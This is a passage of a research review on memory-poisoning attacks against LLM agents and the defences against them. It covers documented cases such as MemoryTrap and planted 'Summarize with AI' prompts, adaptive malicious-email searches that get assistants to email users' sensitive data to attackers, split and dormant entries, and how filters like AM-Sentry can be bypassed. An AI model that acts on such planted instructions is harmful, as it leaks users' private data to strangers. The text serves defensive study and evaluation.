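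All four did much worse when the text contained no visible command. PromptArmor caught 84.4% of attacks with an explicit instruction or trigger but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary information. One such attack was a network manual that described entering a password on the attacker's site as routine procedure. The sentence would be normal if the address were genuine, so the filter has nothing suspicious to detect.

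Training PIGuard on memory-poisoning examples raised its detection of these attacks from 18.3% to 46.7%. However, it then caught slightly fewer of the explicit attacks and flagged 5.3% of harmless examples, up from 0.3%. An adapted version of PromptArmor did slightly worse than the original. Dash and colleagues infer that the weakness is structural and that the system should check entries as the agent writes them to memory, when it can compare them with what the agent is allowed to store.

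Dong and colleagues had encountered a similar problem with MINJA. They asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious queries, using a prompt written for the medical attack. GPT-4o flagged 131 of 135 attack queries on one set of medical records but none of the 135 on the shopping agent. With a general prompt, it flagged 53 of the shopping attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on the medical records.

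### Documented cases

MemoryTrap, an attack found by Cisco researchers, poisons the memory of Claude Code. A user asks the agent to set up a software project, the agent offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user agrees. A package can run its own code during installation, and in the demonstration this code overwrote the agent's memory files for every project. It also changed the global settings so that a hook added the attacker's text to the context before every prompt. In the version Cisco tested, the harness loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into the system prompt.

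When the researchers then asked where to store a secret access key, the poisoned agent recommended a source file that the user would share with the rest of the project, and gave no warning. The effect lasted across sessions, projects and restarts. Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. This reduces the authority of a poisoned memory file but doesn't restrict who can write to it. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the user's account on the machine as fully trusted, including scripts running under it, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

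MemoryTrap is therefore closer to AgentPoison than to an attack by email. The attacker was already running code on the user's computer and could have done other damage without touching the memory. Using memory made the attack persistent, which is why OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* cites it as an example of ASI06, the entry on memory and context poisoning in OWASP's list. Cisco's demonstration covered a single user's machine, but Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, warned in an interview for Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that a poisoned memory can also reach other users and agents.

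In a June article on guarding AI memory, Microsoft (2026) describes a second case, a hypothetical attack based on reports from Johann Rehberger and two other security researchers. An assistant reads a shared document with hidden instructions and does nothing at first. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant writes the attacker's text into its memory. A check that runs only when the document is open would miss the later write to memory.

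The clearest evidence of memory poisoning outside research comes from Microsoft's February report. Over 60 days, Microsoft researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies designed to plant a recommendation in the assistant's memory. The companies hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Free software for making these buttons is available online.

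Because the text arrives as the user's own message, a rule that treats only emails and web pages as untrusted wouldn't stop it. Dash and colleagues exclude attackers who can write as the user, so MPBench doesn't measure this route. Microsoft counted attempts and reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The report doesn't establish how many recommendations the prompts changed.

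Memory can also be poisoned through add-ons, such as the skills that OpenClaw users can install, which combine instructions and code published by other people. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes a skill that adds its own text to files that OpenClaw loads at the start of every run. The text can remain after the user deletes the skill, which is presented as a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 public skills, classed 49 as likely malicious and described one of them, apparently the same skill, as poisoning the agent's memory. VirusTotal thought the skill's current content looked like an art project or a social experiment.

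Microsoft found that every company in its report was a real business promoting itself, not a hacker or scammer. Criminal use seems rare so far. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, from November 2026, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that attackers are not yet using the technique broadly and that most demonstrations come from researchers. The known cases may understate its use, because these attacks are hard to find. Kasabji notes that they may involve no malware or stolen password for ordinary security tools to detect, and that a planted memory can go unused until it is retrieved in a conversation weeks later.

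## How protection and its cost in completed tasks are measured

Researchers test a defence both on runs that contain an attack and on ordinary work, because a defence that stops every attack may also stop the agent from doing its job. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. For Piet and colleagues, that goal is an email to the attacker containing what the user has just told the assistant. They can score each run by checking whether the email was sent, without judging the wording of an answer.

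*Benign utility* is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes without an attack, and *utility under attack* is the share it completes in attacked runs. The two are comparable only if the same checker grades both. *BackdoorAgent* (2026), a framework for testing agents against hidden triggers, grades both with unit tests for code and exact matching for answers to questions.

Utility under attack is easy to misread. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and a sliding-window memory, every attack by Piet and colleagues succeeded, yet the assistant completed 90% of the users' tasks in the same sessions. A user who got good advice on a tax return had no sign that a stranger had received the figures. Utility under attack also didn't reflect most of the drop in completed tasks caused by their strictest defence, which blocks outgoing email after the agent has read untrusted content. It stayed at 87.5% to 90% across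 the four memory designs, because the users in those sessions wanted advice, which didn't require sending email. Benign utility, which included tasks that did require sending email, was 51% to 71%.

A *false block* occurs when a defence stops something legitimate, such as a harmless email or a permitted tool call. Even a low rate matters, because most of what an agent reads is harmless. If one email in 1,000 were malicious, the PromptArmor filter would catch about 68 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 emails and flag 999 harmless messages, at the rates Dash and colleagues measured. The number of false blocks doesn't determine the number of lost tasks, because an agent can sometimes work around a blocked step, while in other cases that step is the whole task.

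False blocks can also increase after a defence is in place. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a defence that writes its own rules after observing a harmful run. An attacker can carry out a real attack so that the defence stores a rule which keeps disrupting legitimate work. The rule still blocks the original attack, so a developer who monitored only the attack success rate would not notice the disruption.

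The share of completed tasks doesn't capture every drawback of a defence. Having a second model inspect every memory uses more tokens, which cost money, and increases latency, the time the user waits for a response. *Weighted Memory Tree* (2026), which tests a memory design against planted entries, reports token use and latency alongside attack success and task success. Interruptions to the user are harder to count. When the strictest defence in the email test blocks a message, the agent receives an error and the task fails. A real assistant could ask the user to approve the message and then complete the task, but this would interrupt the user. If a paper counted such tasks as completed and left out the interruptions, the defence would appear to have no drawbacks.

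### An email that waits 100 sessions

In the test by Piet and colleagues, the attacker can only send the user an email. The user asks the assistant to read out new messages, which may put text from the malicious email into the assistant's memory. After 100 harmless sessions, the user asks for help with a sensitive topic (finance, health, law, tax or identity documents) and includes personal details. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the user's message to the attacker.

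The researchers ran this test on the four memory designs and on an assistant without memory. With no defence, the attacks succeeded at the following rates.

| Memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, with emails developed against GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Explicit list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| RAG | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Sliding window | 100% | 60% | 35% |

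The row without memory is a control. The 5% for Gemini is a single success, which the paper doesn't explain. The malicious email may still have been in the inbox, where the assistant could have read it again.

The length of the delay made little difference. For Gemini, the attack's success rate was already high when the sensitive request came immediately after the malicious email, and it did not decline steadily over 100 sessions. The order of the harmless sessions mattered more. When the researchers shuffled the 100 sessions 20 times, the attack success rate had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points with RAG and 33 with the sliding window. With the sliding window, the attack always succeeded in 14 of the shuffles and did much worse in the other six. A test that uses only one order could therefore give a result far from the average.

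These rates also apply only if the user eventually raises the topic the attacker chose. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studied planted memories that stay dormant. When these memories were meant to change an agent's actions, the agent retrieved them for 94% to 98% of later requests close to the attacker's goal, but for only 13% to 18% of more distant ones. The whole attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases with related requests, depending on the model, and in at most 5% with unrelated ones. An average across both would depend heavily on the mix of requests in the test.

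### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack uses the same text against every defence. If it fails, the defence stops that text, but a real attacker could write another. An adaptive attack is a harder test because researchers optimise it against each defence.

Piet and colleagues automated this process. For each combination of topic, memory design and defence, their program keeps a pool of candidate emails. A language model writes new variants, and the program tries each one on a fresh copy of the assistant. Another model scores the attempt from 1 to 10, explains why it failed and suggests improvements. Better emails replace weaker ones, but the pool retains emails of different lengths and styles so that the search doesn't narrow to one approach too early. The search ends when an email gets a perfect score or the program reaches a limit on attempts.

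The program develops each email on one training case. The researchers then try the best email on four test cases with different names, details and wording, so an email that works only because it fits the training case will fail. They also assume the attacker knows the assistant's system prompt, memory design and tools. A real attacker may not know all this, but could build a similar assistant and practise on it.

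A failed attack is hard to interpret without an adaptive search, as the results for GPT-5 show. The researchers considered a full search against GPT-5 too expensive, so they reused the emails developed against GPT-5-mini. With Mem0, the success rate was 85% on GPT-5-mini and zero on GPT-5. GPT-5 may resist this kind of attack, or it may only resist emails tailored to a different model. With RAG, the reused emails still succeeded 70% of the time on GPT-5. The researchers expect a search against GPT-5 itself to produce substantially higher rates.

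Even an adaptive search may miss an attack that works. GPT-5-mini's 15% with the explicit list came entirely from the tax topic, where the email succeeded in three of four cases. On the other four topics, the search found no email that worked in the test cases, although a longer search might have. A low rate after an adaptive search is better evidence than a low rate against a fixed attack, but it is only a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. Ruling out untried attacks requires a proof. Piet and colleagues give one for their policy of blocking outgoing email, but it holds only if the harness correctly labels everything from untrusted sources.

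### Why one average misleads

Piet and colleagues measured benign utility on seven task types, which differ in whether they require memory, the inbox or an outgoing email. Gemini's scores without any defence were as follows.

| Task | Explicit list | Mem0 | RAG | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall something the user said in an earlier session | 80% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall the assistant's own earlier suggestion | 55% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
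| Recall something from a session that also used the inbox | 80% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Reply to an email with text the user dictates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reply using information from a session that also used the inbox | 60% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Reply using information from an earlier session without inbox use | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall something after about a million tokens of other text | 65% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
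| *Arithmetic mean* | 74% | 94% | 99% | 86% |
| *Harmonic mean* | 72% | 93% | 99% | 0% |

With the sliding window, the assistant completed every task of six types but none of the seventh, because the information those tasks needed had dropped out of the context. The arithmetic mean of the seven completion rates is 86%, higher than the 74% for the explicit list, with which the assistant completed some tasks of every type.

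The harmonic mean is the number of task types divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their scores, and it counts as zero if any score is zero. A large gap between the two averages indicates that at least one task type works badly or not at all, but not that a defence caused the problem. The sliding window's harmonic mean is already zero with no defence, so it can't fall further if a defence makes performance worse.

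A single answer can also change the harmonic mean greatly. GPT-5-mini with a sliding window scored 5% on the seventh type, apparently one success in 20, and had a harmonic mean of 27%. Without that success, the harmonic mean would have been zero.

Neither mean reflects how often users need each type of task. An agent that fails at one type and completes all others will complete 95% of a user's requests if that type makes up 5% of them, but 60% if it makes up 40%. The share of requests completed is the sum of *w* × *u* over all task types, where *w* is a type's share of requests and *u* is the agent's success rate on it.

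Piet and colleagues looked for realistic shares but found no public data on how people use email assistants with memory. They considered combining the question types in a memory benchmark with a study in which about 38% of business emails received a reply. They decided against this because the benchmark reflects what its designers wanted to test, and the study looked at people emailing each other without an assistant.

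In three invented user profiles, recall over very long histories makes up 45% (recall-focused), 40% (balanced) and 30% (email-heavy) of requests. With these shares, Gemini with an undefended sliding window completes 55%, 60% and 70% of requests respectively, although all three figures and the 86% average come from the same test results. The profile also affected which limit on memory writes offered the best trade-off. If researchers publish separate scores for each task type, developers who know what their own users ask for can replace the invented shares.

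### What 20 cases can show

Each attack success rate in the email test comes from 20 cases, four on each of the five topics, so a single case changes the rate by 5 percentage points. If a defence stops all 20 attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. This one-sided 95% bound assumes the cases are independent, and is the true rate *p* at which the chance of no successes in 20 cases, (1 − *p*)^20, falls to 5%.

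Differences between memory designs are uncertain for the same reason. Attacks on Gemini succeeded in 16 of 20 cases with Mem0 and in all 20 with the sliding window. If both designs were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

The cases also aren't fully independent, because the four cases on a topic use the same malicious email. With Gemini and Mem0, the emails succeeded in all 16 cases on four topics but in none of the four cases on identity documents. If the cases on a topic always had the same outcome, 20 failed attacks would count as only five independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 14% to 45%. The actual bound is somewhere between the two, since some emails worked in only some of their four cases.

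Adding runs doesn't help much if they repeat the same case. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested six defences and an undefended baseline on nine open-weight models, with 40 attacked and 40 ordinary runs per model under each condition, or 5,040 runs in total. All of the attacked runs used the same malicious documents, and the models were set to always choose the most probable next token. In almost every set of 40, the attack therefore succeeded either every time or never. These repetitions show that a result was stable in one environment, but not that it would hold for a differently worded attack. Leong also calculates that if a defence lowered attack success from 10% to zero, 40 runs per condition would have only a 21% chance of detecting the difference.

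### When the test itself is faulty

The agents in Leong's tests can search a collection of company documents. In the first session, the collection contains a false rule that all outgoing email must also go to the attacker's address, and the user asks the agent to find and save compliance rules. Two harmless sessions follow. In the fourth session, the user asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email. The attack succeeds if the agent sends an email to the attacker.

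An early test of 21 commercial models recorded no successful attacks in 210 runs, but the document collection was empty, so the agents' searches for rules returned no malicious instruction to follow. With the false rule in the collection, three Gemini models that had seemed safe sent the email in one, five and ten out of ten runs. Leong therefore proposes the Retrieval-Fidelity Criterion, under which a memory-poisoning test is valid only if the agent can retrieve the malicious document through the channel it would use during the attack.

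A test can meet this criterion and still be unrealistic. In the tests on open-weight models, the collection held only three documents, two of them malicious, and 96% of searches returned all three. The agent almost always saw the attacker's text, so these tests don't show how often it would find that text among thousands of ordinary documents.

Leong's other rule, the Defence Attribution Validity Criterion, is for deciding whether a defence caused an improvement. The undefended attack must succeed again after researchers restart the software running the model, and defended and undefended runs must not differ systematically before the defence acts. Under this rule, Leong does not credit two defences that appeared to work. Attack success on Qwen-3.5-122B fell from 100% to zero with a stricter system prompt, but the original 100% did not recur on a freshly started machine. A filter for recalled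 memories appeared to have the same effect on a version of GLM-4.7-Flash, but the defended and undefended runs had already diverged in the first session, before the filter acted.

The October 2026 version of the paper also corrects a bug in Leong's tests of commercial models. The memory tool had mixed up the parts of each save request, so it stored only a label and discarded the attacker's rule. GPT-5.1 sent the email to the attacker in all ten runs with the bug fixed, and in none when Leong put the bug back on the same day. Leong then repeated the tests on all 29 commercial models, and the new results replace those in the earlier version. Eighteen models sent an email to the attacker at least once, and seven of those did so in at least nine out of ten runs.

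An agent with a broken memory can thus look secure. Benign utility should reveal the problem, because the agent would also fail at ordinary tasks that need memory. Leong's measure of ordinary work would not have revealed it, because the task requires no memory from earlier sessions and counts as complete if the agent attempts the email, whoever the recipient is. In runs without an attack, every defence scored 100%, including one that removes the agent's tool for recalling memories. The email test by Piet and colleagues would have revealed a broken memory, because most of its task types depend on memory.

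Low attack success can also result from what the user asks for. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never emailed the attacker in 40 runs each, but the user had asked only for a draft, and these models sent almost no email to anyone. In a small follow-up, Leong supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email. GPT-5.4 then sent it to the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20.

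Counting every call to the save tool as a successful poisoning can make a model look more vulnerable than it is. GPT-5.6-luna called the tool in all ten runs but never stored the attacker's address. GPT-5.6-sol stored the address in 33 of 40 runs, but 18 of those entries included a request for verification before use.

Both email tests use simulated tools, so their rates don't estimate how often an attack would succeed against a commercial product. *Hidden in Memory* also reports manual tests of some of its attacks on the web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and both stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases. The manual tests used attacks that had already worked in the paper's automated tests, so they show that such attacks can work on real products, but not how often they typically succeed.

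### Attacks that unfold over several steps

Some tests score each message or tool call separately and stop once the agent has handled the suspicious text. An article republished by Stuff describes research, conducted with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary, on 2,614 simulated attacks against agents with memory. The attacks used chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers or slow drift. Backdoor triggers and slow drift could escape step-by-step evaluation until their effects appeared in later interactions. In some runs, the agent's behaviour became more suspicious and then less so before the attack took effect, so an apparent recovery did not prove the agent was safe. The article gives no detection rates, so it is unclear how many attacks a step-by-step test would miss.

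Some attacks contain no single step that a check could recognise as harmful. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes an attack that splits a harmful program among several agents and tool results. No agent holds the whole program, and something outside the system assembles and runs it afterwards.

Looking at the whole run helps but doesn't remove the problem. *DriftNet* (2026), a detector trained on complete agent runs, made 26 errors on 1,722 test runs (1.5%), missing 12 attacks and raising 14 false alarms. In 11 of the 12 missed attacks, one or two corrupted steps were hidden in an otherwise normal run, and eight of the 12 had a delayed effect. Memory poisoning usually takes effect after a delay, so a detector's overall error rate may be a poor guide to how well it catches such attacks.

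## Limits on what an agent may write to memory

A stranger's email can't reach later sessions through memory if the harness never stores any of it. Developers have five ways to limit what the harness stores.

| Limit | Rule for the harness |
|---|---|
| Source | Save text only if it comes from a message the user typed. |
| Session | Once the agent has used a tool that reads outside content, save nothing more until the session ends. |
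| Size | Cut every entry to 80 characters before saving it. |
| Number or rate | After a set number of new entries in a session or a day, refuse any more. |
| Approval | Save an entry only after a filter or the user has accepted it. |

Piet and colleagues tested the source, session and size limits on their email assistant and developed new malicious emails against each one. The next table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the arithmetic and harmonic means of benign utility over the seven task types.

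| Limit | RAG | Mem0 | Sliding window | Explicit list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85%, 99/99 | 80%, 94/93 | 100%, 86/0 | 85%, 74/72 |
| User's messages only | 5%, 89/70 | 10%, 76/50 | 5%, 75/0 | no sound way to enforce it |
| No writes after untrusted content | 5%, 71/0 | 5%, 66/0 | 0%, 57/0 | 0%, 54/0 |
| Entries of at most 80 characters | 30%, 89/88 | 20%, 79/64 | no separate entries to cut | 85%, 59/48 |

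A rate of 5% is a single success, and the assistant had one even without memory. On GPT-5-mini, the source and session limits stopped every attack. Both limits therefore protect strongly against this attack, but they interfere with different tasks.

### Source and session limits

Without a limit, the harness can store the malicious email's text when the assistant reads it out to the user. The source limit discards the assistant's replies and all tool results, so the email's text never reaches the store.

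The assistant loses its own suggestions in the same way. If it recommended a plant for the garden last week, it can't look up which one. With RAG, its success at recalling earlier suggestions fell from 95% to 25% on Gemini and from 100% to zero on GPT-5-mini. On Gemini, it completed every task of the other six types. With Mem0, recall over very long histories also fell, from 90% to 60%. The paper's text reports that the source limit produced gains of 42 percentage points on two kinds of email reply with Mem0, but its detailed results show gains of 5 points and zero.

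Under the session limit, the harness flags each session as "trusted" until the assistant calls either of its two tools for reading the inbox, then skips every later write to memory in that session. The assistant keeps its own suggestions but forgets anything the user says after the assistant reads the inbox. If a user checks their messages and then mentions an event's budget, they will have to mention it again next week, even though the budget didn't come from the inbox. On Gemini, scores for both task types that depend on such information fell to zero with all four memory designs, so the harmonic means are zero. Scores for the other task types hardly changed, except that Mem0 again lost some recall over long histories.

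With the explicit list, the blocked save does nothing and returns no error, so the model has no sign that the save failed and may tell the user that it will remember the budget. An error message would let the model report that it can't.

The better choice depends on what users ask for. The following shares of completed requests are for Gemini with RAG, weighted by the three invented user profiles.

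| Profile | No limit | Source limit | Session limit | Size limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall-focused | 99% | 87% | 91% | 94% |
| Balanced | 99% | 94% | 82% | 92% |
| Email-heavy | 99% | 90% | 72% | 90% |

Piet and colleagues therefore recommend RAG with the session limit for the recall-focused profile and RAG with the source limit for the other two profiles. The size limit did well in this comparison but let through 30% of the attacks.

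Both recommended limits rely on the harness to label text correctly. The source limit would let the agent save the advertising prompts that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, because they arrive as the user's own message. The session limit fails if a developer forgets to list a tool that reads outside content, such as one that opens calendar invitations.

### When the model does the writing

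With RAG, Mem0 and the sliding window, the harness takes text straight from the conversation, where each message is labelled as coming from the user, the assistant or a tool. The harness can enforce the source limit by checking that label. With the explicit list, the harness receives a tool call containing a sentence the model wrote. "The user prefers morning meetings" might summarise something the user typed or something in an email, and the call looks the same in both cases. A malicious email can therefore get the model to save the attacker's text as if it were the user's wish.

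Piet and colleagues tried leaving the separation to the model, but it was very unreliable even with repeated instructions in the system prompt, so they excluded this combination from their results. A harness could instead accept only text copied word for word from the user's messages. That rule would be enforceable, but the model could no longer save a short summary of a user's rambling account of their week.

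The session limit works with the explicit list because it doesn't depend on where a sentence came from. The harness runs the inbox tool, so it can detect whether the assistant has opened the inbox. On Gemini, the limit reduced attack success from 85% to zero but also reduced mean utility from 74% to 54%.

### Short entries

To work after a long delay, the planted text must specify both when the agent should act and what it should do, including where to send the message. The size limit is meant to separate these parts. If the harness splits the text into 80-character pieces, a question about tax may retrieve the piece that mentions tax without the piece with the attacker's address. Short text may also be less persuasive to a model trained to resist such instructions. Piet and colleagues chose 80 characters because it was less than a fifth of the average length of the successful emails in a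 small sample.

An attacker can respond by writing a shorter instruction that fits into one entry, which keeps its parts together. The automated search does this whenever longer versions fail. With the explicit list on Gemini, 17 of 20 attacks succeeded both with and without the limit. Two features of the list probably helped the attacks. The model writes the entries and can condense a long email, and the harness supplies the whole list at every user message, so even an instruction spread over several entries comes back complete.

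With RAG, the emails developed against the size limit succeeded in half of the cases on finance, health and identity documents, and in none on law and tax. The failures on law and tax may only mean that the search found no short email that worked. With Mem0, attacks on identity documents failed in all four cases without the limit but succeeded in two of four with it. Shorter entries are unlikely to have helped the attacker, so the search without the limit probably missed an email that works.

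The source and size limits have the same mean utility with RAG, 89%, but the size limit spreads its losses over several task types. Utility fell from 100% to 70% on replies that use information from an earlier session, and from 95% to 75% on those that draw on a session with inbox use. If the harness still retrieves eight chunks, they contain at most 640 characters in total instead of 4,096, so the details a reply needs are more likely to be missing. The losses were larger with the explicit list, where simple recall fell from 80% to 50% and replies based on a session with inbox use fell from 60% to 20%. On Gemini, applying this limit to an explicit list would lower mean utility by 15 percentage points and add no protection.

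### Caps on the number or rate of writes

It is hard to find published tests of a cap on how many entries an agent may save or how quickly it may save them. The way other attacks work still gives some idea of what a cap could do.

A cap on the number of entries could stop flooding attacks, which rely on writing many of them. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, describe an attack called Zombie Agents that works only if an agent with RAG memory stores the same text hundreds of times. A limit of 20 entries per session would slow this attack, but a check for duplicates would also stop it and would rarely inconvenience users. MINJA, the attack by Dong and colleagues on shared memories, used 10 or 15 queries, so a per-user cap would have to be lower than that. Even then it might not help, since Sunil and colleagues saw little difference between two attack queries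 and four.

A cap on the number of memory entries can't stop an attack that needs only one. Piet and colleagues plant their entry with a single email. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* cites a success rate above 80% for AgentPoison with fewer than 0.1% of records poisoned, or fewer than ten in a store of 10,000. AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can edit the store.

A large number of bad entries can also do little harm if the harness seldom retrieves them. One entry that matches a common request can do more damage than hundreds that are never retrieved. *Membrane* (2026) tested a safety guard that learns from stored examples of safe and unsafe requests. When 20% of new entries were poisoned, the success rate of harmful requests rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, while wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. The guard seldom retrieved the poisoned entries, and a second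 check discarded over a third of those it did retrieve.

A badly designed cap could help an attacker. If the harness refuses new entries after the limit, an attacker can fill the allowance with junk, and the user's next request to remember something will fail. If it deletes the oldest entries, a flood of new ones can push out legitimate entries. Legitimate entries may protect the agent, as they did against MINJA in the test by Sunil and colleagues, and *SMSR* (2026) proposes a formal guarantee based on this protection. A separate cap on entries that come from emails or web pages would keep them from using up the user's own allowance.

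### Approval by a filter

A filter checks each entry separately, so it can save a contact's new phone number and reject an instruction to copy every invoice to a stranger. It may not catch a false phone number, though, because a false number looks just like a real one.

The most detailed design is AM-Sentry, which Torres and colleagues published in July 2026 together with an attack called GhostWriter. In GhostWriter, the attacker sends an email or calendar invitation with a false claim, for instance that a colleague's address has changed. The agent stores the claim, and the user's next email to the colleague goes to the attacker. The researchers tested 16 such scenarios on five memory systems, including Mem0, with four models. Without a defence, the agents stored the claim about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time.

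Each scenario had a directive version that gave orders and a descriptive version that stated false facts or made polite requests. PromptArmor, the prompt-injection filter that did best in MPBench, caught 85% of the directive versions but only 6% of the descriptive ones. DataFilter caught neither kind. The researchers therefore concentrated on the descriptive versions when they tested AM-Sentry.

AM-Sentry has three alternative saving policies. Under S1, a language model answers a single question, whether the information is likely to be useful later. Under S2, the model gives the entry four scores from 0 to 1, for the origin of the text (*o*), its trustworthiness (*r*), its type (*t*) and its usefulness (*u*). Ordinary code then saves the entry if it meets two conditions:

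- 0.6*u* + 0.4*r* is greater than 0.4
- *t* × (1 − *o*) is less than 0.6

The second condition is meant to keep out risky text of doubtful origin. It calculates risk by multiplying the type score by 1 − *o*, where *o* is the origin score. An instruction (type score 1) in an untrusted email (origin score 0.2) has a risk of 0.8, so the harness rejects it. The same instruction from a client (origin score 0.5) has a risk of 0.5 and passes. Contact details have a type score of only 0.1, so their risk can never exceed 0.1, even if the sender is unknown. A false change of address, the paper's own example, therefore always passes this condition if the model correctly classifies it as contact details.

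S3 is stricter. The model scores the entry on seven points, with higher scores for safer or more useful text. The harness rejects the entry immediately if the score for vulnerability is below 0.6, which includes text that could change the agent's behaviour. Otherwise it calculates

0.6 × (average of the scores for sensitivity and source) + 0.4 × (average of the scores for contradiction, instruction, verifiability and justification)

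and rejects the entry if the result is below 0.4. A second model then looks for signs that the text manipulated the first. It receives the scores and information about the source but not the text itself, so instructions in the text can't influence it directly.

AM-Sentry can also screen memories at retrieval. A model drops any that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, contain instructions or come from an untrusted outsider whose claims it can't verify. It may keep an instruction from a trusted source.

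The less strict policies stopped few descriptive attacks. S1 saved nearly all of them to memory on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 97% on GPT-5.4-mini and about 80% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. S2 saved 70% to 84% on Gemini, at best 71% on GPT-5.4-mini, and about as many as S1 on DeepSeek. A-MAC, an earlier system for deciding what an agent should remember, saved 84% on average. It selects entries only for usefulness, so any attack it stops is a side effect.

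S3 saved 15% on average across these three models. On Llama 3.1 8B it saved 77%, because the small model had difficulty with the strict format. With the retrieval screen added, the complete attack succeeded on the three stronger models less than 12% of the time on average, and on Llama 20% of the time.

The screen's own effect on the stronger models is uncertain. If the 15% of attacks that S3 saved to memory had changed behaviour as often as they did without a defence, about 9% of attacks would have succeeded without the screen. The screen probably did help on Llama, where S3 had saved most attacks to memory.

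To measure utility, Torres and colleagues gave the agents 32 emails and calendar events from an invented work week, then asked questions and set tasks, some involving details that had changed during the week. They report full results mainly for A-Mem, one of the five memory systems. Using S3 or the retrieval screen lowered A-Mem's F1 score by up to 0.04 (F1 measures how closely an answer matches a reference, from 0 to 1). The agent chose the correct tool about as often as before. Performance fell more with Llama because it rejected many useful memories. ExpeL, which stores past action plans instead of facts, performed worse as the policies became stricter.

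These losses look much smaller than those from the source and session limits, but the two studies measure different things, and Torres and colleagues don't report the share of tasks completed from start to finish. The test week may also have been easy for a filter. In the paper's examples, genuine changes of room or date come from colleagues, while the attack comes from an outside vendor. A real client who changes their address would look much more like the attacker.

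The researchers chose the weights by intuition and tested AM-Sentry only against attackers who didn't know about it. *Hidden in Memory* shows that attacks can succeed far more often when they are adapted to a defence. It tested automatically optimised instructions that told assistants not to save planted text. On Kimi-K2.6, a fixed attack got into memory 6.2% of the time, but one adapted to the instructions did so 64.6% of the time. On DeepSeek-v4, the rate rose from 0.4% to 21.8%. These figures don't carry over to AM-Sentry, because the defence in *Hidden in Memory* works through the assistant's own prompt, but they are a reason to treat AM-Sentry's 12% as a minimum.

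Dash and colleagues suggest checking a memory entry against the agent's permissions, such as which addresses it may contact, instead of against known attacks. This check would reject a false change of address however it was worded, but it would also reject a genuine one until someone updated the list of permitted addresses.

### Split and dormant entries

A filter that examines one entry at a time can also miss harm that appears only later. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,227 cases built around this problem. In a direct attack, one entry contains the whole false claim. A split attack spreads the claim over several entries. One might record that the company has two servers, another that the new server is faster, and a third might give its address. Each could be true, but together they lead the agent to send its work to the attacker. A dormant entry has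 no effect until a particular event, such as the end-of-month report.

The researchers tested ten models with three kinds of memory. The table shows how often the agent answered correctly without an attack, and how often each kind of attack produced the answer the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Correct without attack | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
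| Check for consistency with existing memory | 93.7% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model as judge | 93.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Moderation filter from Sunil and colleagues | 93.6% | 14.7% | 31.6% | 39.6% |
| Filter for improbable wording | 61.3% | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% |
| Combination of defences | 93.8% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The moderation filter comes from a design by Sunil and colleagues. It looks for suspicious phrases, consults a language model if necessary and saves an entry only if its trust score is high enough. The combination checks entries both when they are written and when they are retrieved.

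Gao and colleagues conclude that the defences available at the time of writing work much less well on split and dormant attacks than on direct ones. This is true of the consistency check, which prevented 89% of the direct attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but 56% of the split ones and 64% of the dormant ones. It is only partly true of the language model used as a judge, which prevented 57% of the split attacks but 75% of the dormant ones, slightly more than the 73% of direct attacks. A dormant entry often states its condition and its unusual instruction openly, so a capable judge can object to it before the condition arises, whereas no single entry in a split attack is objectionable by itself.

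Split attacks work only if the harness retrieves all the necessary pieces together. In 38.6% of the split cases, the pieces got past the defences but the harness didn't retrieve them all. When it did retrieve them all, they caused the harm 83.6% of the time. The harness in this benchmark retrieved only three entries per request, while the assistants built by Piet and colleagues retrieved eight or ten. Retrieving more entries would make it more likely that all the pieces are retrieved together, so the benchmark may understate the danger to agents like these.

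A poor filter can reduce both accuracy and security. The filter for improbable wording cut correct answers by a third when there was no attack, and direct attacks succeeded slightly more often with it than with no defence. It may have rejected legitimate entries that would have contradicted the attacker's.

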